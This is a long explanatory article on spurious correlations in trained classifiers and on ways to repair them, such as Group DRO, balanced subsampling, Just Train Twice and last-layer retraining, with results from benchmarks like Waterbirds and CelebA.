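# Repairing spurious correlations in a trained model: pruning, fine-tuning or retraining from scratch

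## What is a spurious correlation, and why is it often found only after training?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, most photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives both examples. A model can therefore score well on ImageNet partly by detecting flowers and fishermen, but it will do worse on a butterfly on a brick wall. Other researchers call reliance on such patterns "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its questioner's body language.

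Developers often discover such a pattern after the model has been trained, and sometimes after people have started using it. They can then train a new model or repair the existing one. A repair is any change to the trained model that reduces its reliance on the pattern. Published repairs range from further training of the whole network to changing a single weight, one of the adjustable numbers set during training. Which repair is enough depends largely on what the faulty model has learned and what data the developers can still get.

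### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is a part of the input that determines the label, such as the bird in a picture of a bird. A spurious feature, such as the lake behind a duck, correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the true labelling rule. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, background artefacts, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data as examples, and notes that gender or race can also be spurious features.

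Core and spurious features are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, because whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* that a sea background may help a model recognise a seagull in ordinary photographs, where gulls and sea often appear together. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) note in *Out of Spuriousity* that a spurious feature in the data does harm only when the model relies on it.

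Models come to rely on it because of what ordinary training rewards. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows with the error of the prediction. The formula does not take into account the reason for a prediction. If the background gives the right answer on 95% of training images, a model that uses the background has already removed most of the loss. Neural networks also tend to learn simple features (a patch of blue) before complicated ones (the shape of a bill), which researchers call simplicity bias.

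To measure the damage, researchers divide the data into groups. Each group holds all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The minority groups are the small ones in which the correlation does not hold. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data and the model classifies a fraction $A_g$ of it correctly, then average accuracy is $\sum_g \alpha_g A_g$ and worst-group accuracy is $\min_g A_g$.

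### A worked example: Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The accuracies in the last column below are invented.

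| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 88% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 75% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 97% |

The average of these accuracies, weighted by group share, is 98.2%, although the model misclassifies a quarter of the waterbirds on land. That group hardly affects the average, which would still be 97.3% if the model misclassified every waterbird on land. A model that ignored the bird and used only the background would score 95.0% on average and 0% on both minority groups.

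The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the backgrounds in the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. When they reported the average, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the invented model would average 92.0% over the 5,794 test images. Published averages for standard training on Waterbirds differ in much the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues, who weight by training shares, report 98.1%, while Le and colleagues report 91.5%. Both report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

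The sources disagree about which group has which size. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, and both *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) give the four counts as in the table. Kirichenko and colleagues and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) assign the same numbers to the groups in reverse order, which would make landbirds on water the rarest. This error does not affect worst-group accuracy, because the minimum over groups does not depend on their names.

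### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The label is blond or non-blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. (Le and colleagues swap the two groups of women, listing blond women as 44% of the data; according to the counts in *Mind the GAP*, non-blond women are 44%.) The correlation comes almost entirely from the blond class, where 94% of the faces are women's, compared with about half in the non-blond class.

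Two of the benchmarks consist of text. In MultiNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the pairs used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" disproportionately often in contradictions, so the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. In CivilComments, the model decides whether a comment is toxic or neutral, and the spurious feature is the mention of any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

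Le and colleagues used a version of the ISIC dataset with photographs of 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant skin lesions. A coloured patch is stuck to the patient's skin in 8,349 of the benign cases, nearly half, and in none of the malignant ones. The training data therefore contain no counterexample to the rule that a patch means a benign lesion. To test whether a model had learned that rule, Le and colleagues had to create the missing examples by adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions.

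Standard training leaves a wide gap between the two measures on all five benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the results in the first four rows below, and Le and colleagues measured those in the last row.

| Benchmark | Groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 4 | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 16, overlapping | 92.1% | 55.6% |
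| ISIC | 4, one absent from training | 86.9% | 34.4% |

The accuracies in the worst-group column vary a good deal with the training settings. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0% after 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and 6.7% after one, while Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a baseline of 57.3%. A repair's gain therefore means little without the baseline from the same experiment.

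### Why the fault surfaces late

Hakemi and colleagues write that people usually discover this kind of misbehaviour after deployment. Le and colleagues write that it becomes apparent only after training, possibly late in a model's life. Neither group reports a count of cases, and both are presenting methods for finished models, which gives them some incentive to make the claim, but there are good reasons to believe it.

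One reason spurious correlations are often missed during training is that training accuracy doesn't reveal them. The standard Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, but still got 40% of the worst group wrong at test time. Kumar's explanation is that the network fits the majority examples with one shared rule and each remaining example using details specific to that image. It therefore learns little from fitting the 56 training images of waterbirds on land that would help it classify a new one.

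An ordinary test set is not much better, because developers usually make it by setting aside a random part of their data, where the correlation is just as strong. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would contain about eleven waterbirds on land. Errors on these images would barely affect the average accuracy, and even if someone measured the group separately, each extra mistake would lower its accuracy by about nine points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores clearly overstated how well corrected models would do on test data. It warns that, with only two minority examples to check against, a long search over settings may select a model that gets both right by chance.

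Examining the groups separately also requires group labels, which record the group each example belongs to, and people don't annotate features they haven't thought of. Some features are also invisible to people, and Le and colleagues mention one that networks can exploit, the frequency content of an image.

The failure then shows up when the model is used on data in which the correlation no longer holds. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented this with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a network on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from a third system in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They measured performance by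 AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885), but the drop is too large to be noise.

Further tests point to the hospital as the spurious feature. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this information can't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues then drew training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at the two training hospitals (0.739). With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai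 and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger correlation therefore improved the score on the test that developers would normally run, even though the model performed worse in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital an X-ray came from. They saw that the hospital-specific metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image, stood out in this network, and inferred that a pneumonia model could use the same cue. Later papers often go further than this evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, write that the pneumonia networks relied on the tokens. Cropping the token out would probably not have helped, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the NIH as its source. Zech and colleagues also found that Mount Sinai's emergency department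 and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

Medical models still have the problem. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues used more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer to examine models that predict molecular markers from microscope images. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* explains that a model meant to detect BRAF gene mutations may learn to rely on microsatellite instability, another tumour characteristic that often occurs alongside them. When the researchers tested models within one subgroup at a time, such as only tumours with that instability, accuracy fell substantially. In some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while predictions based on the tumour grade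 that pathologists already assign scored about 75%. The spurious feature is a real property of the tumour, so it is harder to suspect than a piece of metal in the corner of an X-ray film. Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology* reports that the researchers concluded such models cannot yet replace molecular testing, though they may have a role in triage.

### What the repairer has to work with

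By the time someone finds the fault, they may not have access to much of what went into the model. Anyone repairing the model needs at least its weights, and a hospital that bought or downloaded it may have nothing else. Someone who also has the original training data can retrain the model or search the data for minority examples.

Early checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, help with that search. A half-trained model still misclassifies many minority examples, so its errors can be used in place of missing group labels. A finished model that fits 99% or more of its training data makes too few errors for this to work, so Le and colleagues had to use earlier checkpoints to run one of the methods they compared with their own. Kumar proposes a method that needs only the final model. It applies a fixed disturbance to each training input and checks whether the prediction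 flips, which happens far more often for examples that go against the correlation.

Group labels may exist for the whole training set, for a small validation set or not at all. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually every method in this literature uses group-labelled data at least to tune its settings, even if it trains without it, so a paper with "no group labels" in its title or abstract may still use them for tuning. Sometimes the person repairing the model knows only what the spurious feature is. That can be enough to produce labels. For example, someone who knows about the coloured patches can sort the images by hand or paste patches onto images that lack them.

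The remedies differ in how much of the network they change:

- Retraining from scratch repeats the whole task training (usually from a generic pretrained network) with a different objective or different data, as in Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, or *Just Train Twice* (2021), which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong.
- Last-layer retraining freezes the network and fits a new final linear layer on held-out data, typically a small reweighting set with equal groups.
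- Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and continues training some or all of the layers on data in which the correlation is weak or absent.
- Subnetwork extraction learns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, and sets all the others to zero.
- Editing changes a single weight, or removes a direction from the network's internal representation, to cut the influence of the spurious feature on the output.

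## What does retraining the whole model achieve, and what does it require?

Retraining discards what a model has learned about the task and starts over. Repeating standard training with the same data and settings will most likely reproduce the fault, so researchers first change the objective, the data or the weight of each example. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers still use them as baselines for newer ones.

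### Two meanings of "from scratch"

Retraining "from scratch" can mean starting with random weights and repeating everything, including the general pretraining. More often, the developer starts from a generic pretrained network and repeats only the task training, which takes less compute. Almost all the results below are of this second kind. Sagawa and colleagues start from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, or from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. *Just Train Twice* and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) use the same two networks. Idrissi and colleagues randomly initialize only the last linear layer.

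On Waterbirds, "retraining from scratch" means taking a pretrained network, which can already recognise many objects, and training it on 4,795 images. We can learn little from the benchmarks about the effect of repeating the pretraining, or about spurious features that a network learns during pretraining.

### Group DRO

Group DRO is short for group distributionally robust optimisation. In standard training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only about 1% of the objective. Sagawa and colleagues instead average the loss within each group and minimise the largest of these averages:

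$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group afresh at every step, which sometimes made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$ and shift the weights gradually. The weights always add up to one, and each step works as follows:

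1. Draw a group at random, then draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each and $\eta_q$ is 0.01, the default. One draw from a group with a loss of 2 on that draw raises the group's weight to 25.4%. After a hundred such draws, its weight would reach 71% if the other groups' losses stayed near zero. Updating the weights adds less than 5% to the running time of an epoch.

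The new objective achieves little by itself. Once a network fits every training example, as the standard Waterbirds model did, the loss is close to zero in all groups, including the worst one. Group DRO then has nothing left to correct. It works only with strong regularisation, meaning some restriction that prevents the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was stopping after a single epoch. They obtained these worst-group accuracies:

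| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation without Group DRO worsens performance on small groups. Standard training minimises average loss, and a network that can't fit every example lowers that loss most by fitting the large groups.

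Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so training still gives extra weight to the smallest group after its actual loss has fallen. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. In their final comparison, after a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with standard training.

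Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels in validation to choose the settings. For each image benchmark, they trained the full model eight times, three times to compare penalty strengths and five more to try other values of $C$ at one of those strengths. The group labels need not be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, they replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the gender labels.

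### Training on a balanced subsample

A simpler way to break the correlation is group-balanced subsampling, in which the developer cuts every group down to the size of the smallest and then runs standard training on what remains. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, and in those the background no longer predicts the label. On CelebA it leaves 5,548 of 162,770.

The method discards more than 95% of the data on these two benchmarks but does nearly as well as Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues measured an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO, and an epoch took a median of 5 minutes instead of 39. They suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it badly. Starting from a pretrained model presumably helps too, since 224 photographs would hardly be enough to train a network with random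 weights to recognize birds.

A developer could also keep all the data and draw minority examples more often, but this depends much more on regularisation than deleting majority examples does. Idrissi and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly. If training continues without regularisation, the classifier settles on the boundary with the widest margin, and only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies. Deleting examples can therefore move the boundary, while giving some of them more weight doesn't. Their deep networks behaved similarly. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighted groups and by 10.3 for Group DRO, but by only 1.5 for the subsample. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions,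 balancing the groups by deleting data lowers the worst-group error of a widest-margin linear classifier when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

The exception is MultiNLI, where the balanced subsample reached only 68.9%, while Group DRO reached 78.0%. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut helps with few examples and the model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that removing such a mild correlation is not worth losing so much data. Sagawa and colleagues also got a poor result when they reweighted MultiNLI by drawing all six groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

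Subsampling needs group labels for the whole training set, and Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels in validation. For each method and benchmark, they ran 50 random combinations of settings five times each, a total of 250 training runs. A developer could probably manage with far fewer, because the five best combinations for the balanced subsample differed by at most 2.7 points on any benchmark.

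### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, and *Just Train Twice* uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute. The developer trains a standard model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it gets wrong into an error set $E$. A second model, again starting from the pretrained network, then minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

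where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ says how many times each mistake counts. On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 epochs for the first model and a factor of 100.

The error set is a rough substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. The per-group rates in *Just Train Twice* imply that slightly more than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. The first model probably misclassified these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, which biases it towards "landbird". Removing these examples from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, whereas replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The method therefore works partly by correcting the class imbalance and partly by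 finding examples that break the correlation.

On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Across four benchmarks, it closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO.

The method needs group labels for validation, but not for training. When the researchers chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than standard training tuned with group labels. The labelled set can be small, though. The method still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, but only 76.0% with half as many.

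Tuning takes many runs because every change to the first model or to $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ requires a new second model. The MultiNLI search covered three values of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, two lengths for the first run and a choice of two optimisers for each run, which required 24 second models. The Waterbirds search covered nine combinations of other settings for each value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$.

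### How much of the gain comes from the validation labels

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, giving each the same number of trials and choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy in validation. They also included a method that draws each class equally often, which needs only class labels in training. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
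|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balanced classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Balanced subsample of groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Standard training does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the other papers. On CelebA it scored 79.7%, while *Just Train Twice* reports 47.2% for a baseline that was also tuned on worst-group accuracy. A broader search over settings may explain much of this difference. Idrissi and colleagues got their best result with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight penalty of 0.1, which was not one of the three combinations tried in the earlier experiments. Against the stronger baseline, Just Train Twice no longer has an advantage on CelebA, although its results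 there varied a lot between repeats (a standard deviation of 7.7 points).

A developer can sometimes remove much of the fault by repeating standard training many times and keeping the model that does best on the minority groups. This still requires group labels to identify that model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 19.7 for Just Train Twice, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for the balanced subsample. Using group labels in training made less difference: the balanced subsample, which needs them, beat balancing the classes, which doesn't, by only 2.6 points. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples should therefore label validation data first.

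This selection is easier on Waterbirds than it would normally be, because the validation set, like the test set, splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most developers would have.

### Full-training methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods add to Group DRO. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, keep a worst-group loss but also control how the network represents its inputs. They work with embeddings, the vectors that the network passes to its final layer, and average them within each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a spurious direction, since only the background changes. The difference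 between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. The training objective is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ grows when the groups are further apart along the spurious direction and when the final layer's weights align with that direction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$ behaves the same way for the core direction. Training therefore pushes the network to bring the two backgrounds together and keep the two kinds of bird apart. This training requires a group label for every training example.

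Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 92.1% and 92.7%. They list Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, 12.6 points lower than their method, but they took that figure from another paper. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds in 2019. Against their original results, the newer method is about level on Waterbirds and 2.5 points ahead on CelebA.

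In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) generate extra images instead of using human group labels for training or validation. They use a pretrained image encoder to sort each class's training images into clusters of similar pictures. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce new images of a given class in the style of a given cluster. The new images double the size of the training set, and rare clusters get more of them. After standard training on the combined set, they refit the last layer on another generated set with balanced clusters.

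Luo and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for their standard training. Some of the gain may come from refitting the last layer rather than from retraining the whole network. In their comparison, last-layer retraining with real group-labelled validation data scored higher, at 92.9% and 88.3%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or unusual lighting rather than the spurious feature. The method would also require a developer to generate more than 160,000 portraits for CelebA.

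### Can retraining work without new information?

One objection to retraining is that the same data should lead to the same fault. Unless someone improves the balance or adds labels, the training procedure has no evident way to distinguish the bird, which matters, from the background, which doesn't. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a general form of this point from earlier work: without a given division of the data into environments, learning a predictor that works across them "requires additional information or an explicit inductive bias" (a built-in assumption about which patterns to prefer). The paper's own method divides the training data without group labels, according to how clearly each example belongs to its class. It reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to labels. But it still needs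 group-labelled validation data to refit the last layer, tune it and choose the final model.

Proponents of methods that avoid annotation can argue that the data often already contain the missing information. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird always matches the label, but the background points to the wrong label in 240 images. Those images are enough to distinguish the two features, so the problem is to find them and give them enough weight in training.

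Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, show when this is possible in a simplified model of the data. In their model, the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength $B$, and the two agree in a share $\rho$ of the examples. A minority example then lies closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of its own whenever

$$(2\rho - 1)^2 B^4 > 1$$

For the minority examples to stand out, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature if the two agree 95% of the time, but more than twice as strong if they agree 60% of the time. Li and colleagues use this test to repair a frozen network rather than retrain one, but Just Train Twice depends on a similar idea, because its error set is useful only if the first model relies on the spurious feature.

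The extra information these methods use is thus an assumption about what a spurious feature looks like, which can be wrong. Some methods, for example, assume that the simpler feature is the spurious one. Li and colleagues point out that this fails on coloured digits when the task is to name the colour instead of the digit, because colour is then the core feature. Luo and colleagues' method also uses outside knowledge from its pretrained encoder and image generator.

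None of these methods can give more weight to a group that has no examples. The skin lesion data described earlier contain no malignant lesion with a coloured patch, so Group DRO has no loss to compute for that group and a balanced subsample would be empty. Instead of pasting in the missing patches, a developer could delete the benign images that contain one and train on the rest. The training data would then contain no patches, so the developer would still have to test how the network responds to one.

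## Does a biased model still contain the features it needs?

Most repairs that take less compute than full retraining leave the network largely as it is, so they depend on the assumption that it has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Changing how the last layer of a biased Waterbirds model uses its features may be enough if the model can tell a duck from a sparrow, but not if it has learned only to recognize lakes and forests. The assumption holds up well on the standard benchmarks, partly because of pretraining, but researchers have built data sets on which it fails.

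### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the assumption by removing the spurious feature. They took pretrained ResNet-50 networks and trained them on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

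| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

For the network in the third row, this training included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network misclassified most of its worst group, but on images without backgrounds it did almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

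The network's raw output scores, called logits, help to explain this. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for its two parts:

$$z(\text{bird on background}) \approx z(\text{bird alone}) + z(\text{background alone})$$

Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", and a duck contributes +2 and a forest −3 (both numbers are invented). A duck in a forest scores −1 and is classified as a landbird. Without the forest, it scores +2 and is correctly classified as a waterbird. The network has the information about the duck, but the forest outweighs it.

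The network in the last row of the table was trained on images without backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 75.2%, hardly better than that of the network trained with a 95% correlation. The network trained without backgrounds can't have learned to associate water with waterbirds, so low worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned a spurious correlation.

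The Waterbirds evidence is also limited because these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a new last layer, using group-balanced data. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the rest of the network had also trained on Waterbirds. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that biased training doesn't destroy features a network already has, and weaker evidence about whether a network would learn them from biased data.

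### Decoding the core feature

Removing the spurious feature isn't always a clean test either. If someone blanks out a handwritten digit, the network may treat the empty space as evidence for a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Researchers therefore also use decoding, which measures what information a layer contains regardless of how the network uses it. They freeze the network, record the embedding $e(x)$ that it computes for each input, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label:

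$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(w \cdot e(x) + b)\big)}$$

Fitting the linear classifier changes only its weights $w$ and constant $b$. The groups are the same size in the fitting examples, so the spurious feature can't predict the label. High accuracy on new examples from every group therefore means the embedding contains the core feature in a form a linear classifier can use.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this to the Dominoes data sets, in which each image is two pictures stacked like the halves of a domino. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows, depending on the version, a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The networks started from random weights, so the core feature could not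 have come from pretraining.

When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, decoding recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the top half matched the label in every image, every network scored 0% on its worst group. Decoding still gave high worst-group accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

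A control experiment weakens the result for clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer on complete images. These networks reached 92.1% on the clothes without having seen a coat or dress in the initial training, about as much as networks trained on complete images with a perfect correlation. The general-purpose edge and shape detectors that a network develops to tell 0 from 1 are evidently good enough to separate coats from dresses. The control also roughly matched the networks trained on complete images for the cars and trucks, at 61.4%. Training on complete images clearly helped only for the 7s and 9s, where it gave 99% compared with about 92% for the control. So there is good evidence in just one of the three cases that the network learned the core feature from the biased data when the correlation was perfect.

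The same researchers also varied the correlation in ColorMNIST, where a small network sorts digits into five classes and each class usually appears in a particular colour. With no correlation, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Share of digits in the usual colour | Standard training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
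| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, the network's own accuracy drops sharply while the decoded accuracy barely changes. Above 95%, the decoded accuracy falls too, which suggests that the features themselves have become worse.

CelebA provides some evidence from real photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues left blond men, the minority group, out of the main training, and the resulting network classified only 21.7% of its worst group correctly. Refitting its last layer on balanced training images that included blond men raised this to 89.0%. A network with only ImageNet pretraining and a new last layer reached 73.1%, although its last layer was fitted on different images. The network therefore seems to have learned something about hair colour from the biased training that also works for men.

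### Does Group DRO learn better features?

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether Group DRO, which trains the whole network, produces better features than standard training. On five data sets, they refitted the last layer of each trained network on the same kind of balanced held-out data. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On a sixth data set, of chest X-rays, the training images had no group labels, so they could compare standard training only with a method that weights classes by size. On all six data sets, no alternative beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

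Refitting the last layer also failed to improve the best Group DRO runs on the three data sets where Izmailov and colleagues tested this. They conclude that Group DRO's advantage comes largely from a better last layer. Consistent with this, Group DRO networks often do much worse on the worst group if training continues for too long, but a new last layer recovers most of the drop. The network therefore probably shifts weight towards the spurious feature late in training without losing the core one.

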